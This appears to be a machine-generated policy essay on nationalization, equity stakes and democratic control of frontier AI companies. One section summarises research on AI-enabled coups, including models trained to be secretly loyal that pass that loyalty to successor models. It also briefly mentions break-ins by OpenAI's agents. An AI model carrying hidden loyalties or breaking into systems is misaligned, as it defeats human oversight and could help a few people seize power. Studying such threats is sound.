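The federal government is already a customer of AI companies, but a small one. Anthropic's annualized sales were nearly $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026). Agencies would have to spend about $23 billion a year on Claude to account for half of that, almost thirty times what they spent on all AI in 2024. A company that depended on the government for half its sales would find it very hard to refuse a contract term like "all lawful uses".

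A small shareholding gives officials less influence than full ownership. The government invested $8.9 billion in Intel for about 9.9% of the common stock and got no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. It also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Trump says the stake has made the government about $60 billion, so it may have been a good investment, but it gave the public little say. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* suggests that governments could start with even less influence, such as non-voting shares in AI companies that benefit from public contracts or computing power.

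A veto share, often called a golden share, gives much more control for less money. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the Trump administration obtained one that lets the president block certain plant closures and stop the company from moving production abroad. If an AI developer issued a similar share covering model releases, the president could do what the Commerce Department did to Claude Fable 5 without relying on a doubtful reading of export law. Because a golden share is a private agreement, the president would have to explain a veto to the company only if the agreement required it. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would make officials disclose their evidence and defend a suspension at a hearing.

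In a joint project, companies would pool researchers and computers under government direction. The army ran the Manhattan Project this way, with companies and universities doing much of the work. A fully nationalized company would have to follow the constitutional rules that bind the government. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, must respect the First Amendment because the government created it and appoints most of its directors. A nationalized OpenAI probably couldn't ban a customer for his political opinions, as a private company can.

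### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government takeover. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. He thought the developers would more or less "voluntarily" agree to merge their efforts, perhaps in a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. He also expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

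He described this mainly as a prediction, but he also argued that it was the only sane option. In his view, AI much smarter than people would be the most powerful weapon of its time, and democracies don't leave such weapons to private citizens. Americans keep the government's nuclear arsenal in check through courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders, institutions that have lasted for centuries, rather than by letting companies have arsenals of their own. He wrote that the special governance arrangements at AI companies collapsed at their first test, presumably thinking of November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman and had to take him back within days.

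Aschenbrenner also doubted that a private company could stop a determined Chinese effort to steal its model weights. That would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection of the data centres. He expected competition to push companies to continue despite warning signs, whereas a single project could use part of its lead over China to make a model safe. He thought regulation would be too slow when the situation might change every week.

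The security argument is hard to rebut, because nobody can take back a stolen model. But officials could protect several companies' computers without merging the companies. Aschenbrenner's argument about command depends on how closely AI resembles a bomb, and a bomb has almost no civilian use, unlike a general-purpose model. He replies that private companies could develop AI's civilian uses after the most dangerous period, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology to build the 707 airliner. One of his safeguards, officers who might refuse orders, also gets weaker as AI improves, because a president with AI agents to carry out orders needs fewer officers.

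### Control without ownership

Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, thought the outcome Aschenbrenner described was possible but not the most likely. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI teams were closely integrated with the rest of their business. Officials would also worry about losing the technical lead that competition had produced. Cheng and Katzke expected the government to tighten its control step by step, until the line between regulation and nationalization became unclear.

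They listed thirteen kinds of measure, each ranging from mild to severe. On oversight, for example, the government could collect data on how customers use a model or, at the severe end, place permanent staff inside the company, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. On ownership, it could take a stake of 10% to 25% or buy the whole company. They did not recommend any of these measures.

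Events since then fit their account better than Aschenbrenner's. By December 2026 officials had tested unreleased models, cut off foreign customers' access to two of them and approved a list of institutions that could use one, all without owning a share in the developer. The leading companies had not merged, and no government project existed.

One reader commenting on the essay objected that the legal and economic obstacles would not matter much if officials became frightened enough of superintelligence. That is probably right, and Cheng and Katzke accept that total nationalization might eventually happen. But they also distinguish owning frontier AI from controlling it. The government mostly wants control over hacking, weapons and what reaches China. If it can get that through contracts and export rules, buying an AI company would mainly add cost and lawsuits.

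### The proposals of 2026

The politicians who took up public ownership in 2026 were mainly concerned with who profits from AI and who can slow it down. On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A company with other businesses would have to split off its AI business, so that the public would own shares in the AI business itself.

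A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate its members from a list that Congress draws up, and the Senate would confirm them. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and an annual dividend of 5% could pay every American more than $1,000, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders.

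The arithmetic behind the dividend is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 a person. But companies that are spending heavily on data centres rarely pay dividends, so in its early years the fund would probably have to raise the money by selling shares. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in a decade, and the commission would lose much of the voting power that the bill also promises.

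Altman wants the public to have a much smaller share. In early 2025 he pitched Trump on giving the government stock in OpenAI, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. In June 2026 he asked to meet Sanders to discuss the senator's plan, according to Hajdari (2026), *Public ownership of AI*. By July he was suggesting that each leading company give 5% of its equity to a public fund, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Such a stake would probably improve the industry's reputation while barely limiting its executives' freedom. Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

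Others want the government to take over the companies entirely. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) makes the more limited proposal that, if the companies fail financially, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize".

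Sanders's bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats take over both chambers in January and could try to pass a tax through the budget process, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But Trump could veto it, and the commission's voting powers might not qualify for that process. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes the bill but admits that the idea appeals even to conservatives, according to Ma (2026).

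### Thierer's case against

Adam Thierer argues against all of these plans in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He distinguishes "hard" nationalization, or outright ownership, from "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He rejects both because they assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

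He mainly argues that nobody knows in advance which AI products or techniques will work. Companies find out by trying things, most of which fail. Once the government is a part-owner, officials have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support, and they will tend to protect what they have already paid for. He adds that government control of communications technology has a bad record on innovation and free speech. If the public needs money from AI or protection from it, he would use broad taxes and general regulation.

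American history gives Thierer some support. In 1918 the government put the Post Office in charge of the country's telephone network. The Post Office raised long-distance rates, and the government returned the network to its private owners a year later. Washington has done much better with single projects that had a clear goal, such as the atomic bomb and the moon landing. Thierer's argument is therefore more convincing against a government that sells chatbots than against the project Aschenbrenner expects, whose main customer would be the military.

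He also treats small and large stakes too much alike. If the government held 5% of OpenAI without a vote, officials would not have to choose the company's research methods. But even a small stake would give the government a reason to protect the company. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026). A commerce secretary who suspended that company's best model could wipe billions off the public's investment, and if he suspended a competitor's model instead, the competitor would suspect his motives. A small stake could therefore leave people less protected than they are now.

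Analysts at the Cato Institute (2026) argue that once Washington starts buying stakes in companies, as it did with Intel, politicians will disagree only over who uses the power and for what. In his announcement, Sanders cited Norway and Alaska as precedents, not anything Trump had done. But Trump said in June that he and Sanders were not far apart on economics, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*.

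A government that bought an AI company might lose the people who make it valuable. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at around $200,000, far below what top AI researchers earn. Officials could avoid that cap by hiring a contractor to run the laboratory, as the government does at Los Alamos, but they couldn't stop researchers from moving to a foreign company or retiring.

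### One Western project or several?

Researchers at Forethought, which studies the long-term effects of AI, concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that centralizing Western AGI development in one project was probably a bad idea. They called the question very uncertain and their paper a rough research note.

A merger of Western AI companies would reduce the race between them. But regulation could slow that race too, and competition has some benefits for safety, because companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips might give the United States a bigger lead, and so more time to be careful at the critical moment. But China might respond by centralizing its own AI development, and a president who had justified the merger as a way of beating China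 would find it politically hard to pause.

Forethought also finds the security benefits doubtful. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the intelligence agencies, but it would attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones. The government could instead require several companies to meet high security standards.

The researchers worry most that a single project would concentrate power. No competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have weaker tools. It would also work more closely with the White House, where one president now has to deal with several companies. Officials could write checks and balances into the project, but they could drop those rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

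The events of 2026 support both sides. Two outside organizations, Hugging Face and Transluce, revealed some of the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, and a secret national project would probably have fewer outsiders able to do that. But Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because its competitors would have carried on, and antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down. A merged project would have neither problem within the West. Forethought considered it "pretty feasible" to regulate the race between Western companies, but two years later Congress still has not done so. If Congress continues not to act, the case for several projects gets weaker.

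If governments ran a frontier AI project jointly, no single president would control it. Forethought explored this option in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) but does not plan to take the work much further.

### What the steel seizure case means for AI

A president probably can't take over an AI company on his own authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills so that an imminent strike wouldn't shut them down. Truman said that soldiers needed the steel and that his powers as chief executive and commander in chief covered the emergency. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had given Truman this one. In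 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during labour disputes and had decided against it.

Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that a president is strongest when Congress has authorized what he does and weakest when he acts against its expressed will. When Congress has said nothing, the answer depends on the circumstances. Truman lost despite a war and a genuine shortage. A president who wanted to seize Anthropic would therefore look for a statute. The Defense Production Act once allowed presidents to requisition property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953. A section of the draft law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory military order. Congress wrote it for factories, and it is unclear whether it covers a company that sells access to software.

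The president doesn't need the power to seize a stake in a company that agrees to give one. Trump publicly demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive two weeks before the company gave the government a stake. An AI developer facing export controls might also decide to hand over shares rather than fight.

Congress could authorize a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment would then require the government to pay the owners just compensation, which normally means the market price. A genuine tax does not require compensation, so Sanders tries to avoid this by taking the shares as a tax. betterthanrandom, in the personal newsletter *Wind of change*, calls the plan expropriation whatever its rationale, but that depends on whether it is a genuine tax. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (2026), tax law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah discusses a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and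 Sarah Polcz for companies to pay tax in shares. The government would get each class of share in proportion, so at Meta it would receive some of the high-vote shares that let Zuckerberg control the company. According to Avi-Yonah, they cite public pension funds and Norway's wealth fund as evidence that governments can hold shares in private companies.

But those funds mostly bought their shares. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers when it made them hand over part of their crop. A judge might see taking half the stock of a few companies in the same way. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population, and opponents would say that a tax on stock is a direct tax. The Court has not ruled on anything quite like Sanders's tax.

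Softer controls, such as licence requirements or limits on computing power, carry less legal risk than a takeover. A company can claim that a control is so severe that it amounts to taking its property, but owners usually lose these cases. Courts weigh the financial harm, what investors could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action, under a test from a 1978 case about New York's Grand Central Terminal.

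### What it would cost

OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, which cites the *New York Times*. Buying both companies at those valuations would cost about $3.4 trillion. The actual price could be quite different, because Anthropic has since sold its first shares. It raised $81.3 billion in November (Day 2026, *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup*), less than the $100 billion or more that the earlier report expected.

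The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. A 10% stake in OpenAI and Anthropic, like the government's stake in Intel, would cost about ten times as much as the Manhattan Project, and buying both companies outright would cost $3.4 trillion, or nearly a hundred times as much. The gap is smaller but still large relative to the economy. The Manhattan Project cost less than 1% of one year's national output, while buying both companies would cost more than 10%.

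If the government bought the companies, it could later sell them, so its losses would depend on how fast they lost value, and frontier models become outdated within months. The government would also take on the companies' financial commitments. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, and the roughly 80% it can't cancel is nearly twelve times the cost of the Manhattan Project. The government would still have to deal with Google, Meta and xAI if it wanted the only frontier project in the country.

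Washington could get the companies much more cheaply if they were failing. The government formed Conrail from bankrupt railways, and it took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 and of General Motors in 2009 because they could not survive on their own. It put about $50 billion into General Motors and lost about $11 billion of it. Schneier on Security's plan also relies on the companies failing. But investors would abandon OpenAI or Anthropic only if they stopped believing its models would be worth much, and then the government would have less reason to want them.

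## What would democratic control of frontier AI require?

Public ownership would give officials more control over AI companies, but that control would be democratic only if citizens could control the officials. Supporters of both the Pentagon and Anthropic said they were defending democracy.

### Why elected officials should decide

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, argued for government control in a post on X, quoted in Ben Thompson's Stratechery article *Anthropic and Alignment*. Luckey asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Even a contract term that looks harmless, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the ban is in a supplier's contract, the supplier gets a say in those decisions. Voters can remove a president who makes them badly,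 but not a chief executive such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

Thompson agrees with Luckey but rests his argument on power. In January Amodei compared selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson replies that if AI is that powerful, a company that builds it and sets conditions on the army is becoming a rival to the state. He expects the government to subordinate such a company or destroy it. *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, adds that Anthropic helped bring this on itself by arguing that frontier AI was dangerous enough to need controls like those on nuclear weapons. Officials could use the same argument to say that no private firm should control it.

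Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global risks, objects that Thompson moves from predicting what a powerful government will do to telling people to accept it (Wiblin (2026)). The prediction also fits the facts poorly. A government that feared AI companies as it would fear private nuclear weapons would have acted against all of them, but this one signed contracts with Anthropic's competitors. Wiblin is probably right about the government's motive. But whatever Hegseth's motive was in February, Thompson's argument will get stronger if models keep improving.

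Readers disagreed about what Thompson was defending. The journalist Nilay Patel called his column a case for fascism, while the blogger John Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations (Gruber (2026)). The answer depends largely on who counts as "the government". Thompson wants Congress and the president to decide together, but Gruber pointed out that Congress had taken no part in the affair.

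That absence is the main problem with Luckey's argument too. Elections are a blunt check on classified work, and the Pentagon lawyers who decide whether analysing bought data is lawful are several steps removed from voters. His argument is more convincing for a war, which the public can see, than for secret domestic data analysis.

### Why a company may refuse

In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, Dean Ball, the lead drafter of the Trump administration's AI action plan, defends Anthropic's right to refuse but concedes a lot to the Pentagon. Military contracts routinely contain limits, such as a ban on using a satellite service in certain countries, but Anthropic's terms looked to him more like policy than engineering. He thinks the military probably shouldn't agree to such terms, and that it should have cancelled the contract and told its other contractors not to accept similar ones.

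Ball objects to the punishment because it attacks private property. He imagines the military asking Google for everyone's search records and threatening to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refuses. He sees no difference in principle between that and what happened to Anthropic. He also warns against equating democratic control with government control. Wiblin adds that undemocratic states, such as China and North Korea, are the ones where nobody may refuse the government's offers.

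Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, adds that a promise to stick to "all legal uses" protects people only if officials obey the law, and he doesn't expect Hegseth's department to do so. Even if he is wrong about Hegseth, a future secretary could be less willing to obey the law.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, offers a good test of whether people hold these views on principle. Suppose that in 2029 a new president wants AI to help process asylum claims or enforce civil rights, and xAI refuses to allow it. Anyone who supported Anthropic would have to accept xAI's right to refuse. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that in both cases the company may decline and the government may buy elsewhere.

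His answer is fair, but it shows how little a refusal achieves, because the government will get what it wants from another supplier. A refusal would constrain the government only if one company's model were much better than the rest, and a private veto would be hardest to justify in that case.

Both camps want legislation in the end. Thompson calls for new laws and stronger oversight. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology think tank, wants Congress to clarify the limits and the Pentagon to publish a doctrine on human control and auditing (*Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute*, 2026). In *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), Schneier and Sanders say the public should also demand better legal protection for companies that sell to the government. The camps disagree about what should happen until Congress acts. Ball thinks that passing a law has become "a joke", so people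 who want results look for some other tool. He may be right, but whenever a contract settles a question, Congress feels less pressure to answer it.

One way to choose a rule for the meantime is to ask which mistake would be easier to undo. If a company wrongly refuses to analyse Americans' data, the Pentagon can change suppliers in a few months, but if the government wrongly builds profiles of millions of people, nobody can be sure that every copy is gone. The case for letting companies refuse is weaker for weapons than for surveillance, because soldiers could die while the Pentagon looks for a replacement.

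### When neither side checks the other

Companies and the government sometimes have the same interests, although both arguments assume they don't. From 1945 to 1975, the main American telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams without warrants, and the programme ended only when Congress began to investigate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, phone companies helped the NSA with warrantless surveillance. Their customers sued, and in 2008 Congress gave the companies immunity.

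Sharma and Monalisa, writing in The Indian Express, see a similar merger in AI. Governments still claim to be in charge, but they increasingly use privately built systems to see, classify and predict. Citizens can't see inside the companies that build these systems or vote out their executives.

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, finds evidence of it in the weeks around the White House Accord. Trump threatened AI companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they slowed down, then invited their leaders to sign the Accord. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson attended, and the next morning he revealed that he was investigating several signatories. Days later he joined Trump's AI task force. Austin thinks the Accord's clause on regular meetings works as a soft antitrust waiver, which officials could withdraw if the companies agreed on something the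 officials disliked, such as a slowdown.

She is equally critical of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But the SEC supervises FINRA, and no agency would supervise the new authority.

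The merger is far from complete, since Anthropic is still fighting the Pentagon in court and the FTC has sent it a subpoena. But two organisations can fight over terms and still exclude the public from the decision. If Amodei and Emil Michael had reached a deal in February, Americans might never have learned what the deal let analysts do with their data.

### How a small group could take power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) of Forethought, considers the extreme version of this danger. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running, and other armed units to stand aside. Those helpers can refuse, as Soviet special forces did in August 1991 when the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev wanted them to storm the Russian parliament. The paper warns that AI could do the helpers' work without their ability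 to refuse.

They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and that model could pass on its loyalty while helping to build later models, including those the military buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons far better than anyone trying to stop them. The plotters would not need to automate a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

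Proposed safeguards cover both companies and governments. Developers would forbid their models to help anyone seize power, and government AI systems would follow the law even when a superior orders otherwise. Outside experts would examine models for hidden loyalties, and security would be good enough to stop anyone from secretly changing a model. Developers would also share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, and armed forces would buy from more than one supplier.

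All this is a forecast about models more capable than today's, and no army could yet do without its soldiers. But the safeguards already clash with positions in the Anthropic dispute. A model that won't help with a coup has to refuse some orders from the commander in chief, and the Pentagon's complaint was that a supplier might train a model to refuse orders. The complaint has some force, because a company that can train a model to refuse orders openly can also train it to be secretly loyal to someone. This is why outside inspection is essential to the plan. The Pentagon already has some of the diversity the plan recommends, with eight suppliers for its classified networks, but its secret contracts make it hard to verify whether it follows the other recommendations.

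### Which remedies have worked before

The NSA's phone records programme is a useful test of the remedies proposed for AI because it also involved bulk data on citizens. After September 2001, the agency began collecting records of which Americans called whom, when and for how long. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that the phone company Qwest had refused to hand over customer records while larger companies cooperated, though two of those companies disputed the report. Qwest's refusal may have protected its own customers, but the programme continued without it.

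The courts did little for years. From 2006 a secret court approved the collection after hearing only the government's side. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government was watching them. Four months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked an order covering Verizon's customers. The American Civil Liberties Union could sue because it was one of those customers. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the programme, and that June Congress voted to end the bulk collection.

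The change therefore took a leak, a lawsuit and a statute. The leak came first, and Snowden had to break the law to provide it. Employees now need a safer way to speak up, but California's SB 53 covers only staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and mainly protects warnings about catastrophes or breaches of the act. It would probably not protect an engineer who reported that an agency was using a model to profile a mosque's congregation. Federal rules protect some contractors' employees who report lawbreaking, but much of this kind of analysis is legal, so those rules may not apply.

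An independent regulator could investigate without waiting for a leak. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of members from both houses of Parliament, called for one in September, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The committee found that British regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor stop a dangerous one. The United States already has a small agency that reviews counterterrorism surveillance, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. In 2014 the board's majority found the phone records programme illegal, a year before the court did, but the board can only give advice. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving too few members for it to take official action.

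Rozenshtein prefers a statute because it would survive a change of supplier or president. Congress could decide which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, what companies must or must not build into them, and what officials must report to the public. It has also considered limiting the data that the government can buy. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying many records that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it.

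### Asking the public directly

In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, had about 1,000 Americans help write the rules for a model. Participants voted online on one another's proposed rules and added their own. The researchers turned the widely supported rules into a "constitution", a list of principles that guides a model's training. They then trained a version of Claude on it and compared that version with one trained on a constitution that Anthropic's staff had written.

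Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social categories and did about as well on language and mathematics. This finding is useful for companies that fear public input would make their models worse. But the outside group helped gather opinions, while Anthropic's staff trained and tested the model, so the company kept control of the most important steps.

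*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the method as a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. Because the method looks for broad support, it also has little to offer on questions that split the public, which may well include police use of location data. Legislatures have to decide such questions anyway, and courts protect those who lose.

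Anthropic was also free to ignore the result. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, notes that a small internal team wrote Claude's new constitution, published in January 2026, with advice from the model and some outside experts (Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*). OpenAI did a little more in 2025, when it surveyed over 1,000 people about its rules for models and changed some of them in response (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025), but it still chose which changes to make.

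People can also change their minds when they learn more, which a survey does not measure. In November 2025, researchers at Stanford gave 503 people in the United States and India balanced briefing papers, let them question experts and had them discuss AI agents in small groups. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants were wary of agents in medicine and finance but open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that took part, though the published account includes no promise by either to follow the results.

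Public bodies make similarly vague promises. In November about 150 randomly chosen Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, some of them on AI, and the Commission said these would inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. Landemore wants to go much further. Her process would start with a global consultation through the AI companies' own chatbots, move to live online discussions, and end with citizens' assemblies. She admits that chatbots have skewed values and that the first stage would have limited legitimacy. That stage would also let the companies collect and summarise the public's views on how to control them.

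Kevin Frazier suggests in Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that a randomly selected citizens' council should choose constitutions for models, to serve as a standard for federal purchases. Companies would then have a commercial reason to follow the council's choice. Congress would probably have to require agencies to follow it too, because otherwise the Pentagon could ask for an exemption.

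### One decision under five arrangements

Suppose a federal agency has bought location and browsing records on millions of Americans and wants a model to search them for patterns. The table shows how the decision would work under company terms, an executive order, a statute, an independent agency and public ownership.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can object | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
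| Company terms | The developer's executives, in a contract with the agency | The agency, and the company's staff and investors | The company, in its next contract, or the agency, by changing supplier |
| Executive order | The president | Agency lawyers in private, and Congress in hearings | This president or the next, Congress by statute, or a court |
| Statute | Congress and the president | Anyone, before the vote, and later anyone the law allows to sue | Congress by a new law, or a court if the law is unconstitutional |
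| Independent agency | Commissioners, within limits set by Congress | Anyone, during public comment, and those affected in court | The agency, after a new public process, or Congress or a court |
| Public ownership | The officials who run the company | Staff, Congress, and people who can prove in court that the search affected them | Those officials or their successors, or Congress or a court |

Company terms are the quickest to write, but they give no role to the people whose data is involved, and an agency that dislikes them can go to a company that has accepted "all lawful uses". An executive order would cover every supplier at once, but a president could revoke it at any time, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI after less than fifteen months.

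A statute would be the hardest option to get, but also the hardest to undo. It would need careful wording, since government lawyers could argue that a search is not "surveillance", and it would have to let people challenge searches that they can't prove happened. An independent agency could help by inspecting records of the searches and updating definitions as models change. It would need more power than the privacy board has, and its members would need protection from being dismissed by the president.

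Public ownership would do the least to protect people from government searches. The Constitution already restricts the agency conducting them, so owning the AI developer would add little, and it would remove a supplier that might refuse to help.

These arrangements can work together. A statute could require a judge's approval before officials search data they have bought about Americans. It could also require officials to log each search for an independent agency to inspect. Companies could still refuse to take part, and their employees could report violations to the agency. In the Tulsa example, the analyst would have to persuade a judge before asking a model who had visited the mosque.

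Intelligence officials would object that judges normally want evidence against a particular person, while the purpose of searching bulk data is to find suspects nobody has heard of. The objection is serious, but the phone records programme is evidence against it. The privacy board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. AI might find more in richer data, so Congress could allow a trial that would end on a set date unless Congress voted to renew it, and require officials to report the results. The law behind the phone records programme also had an expiry date, and it lapsed in 2020 when Congress failed to agree on a renewal.
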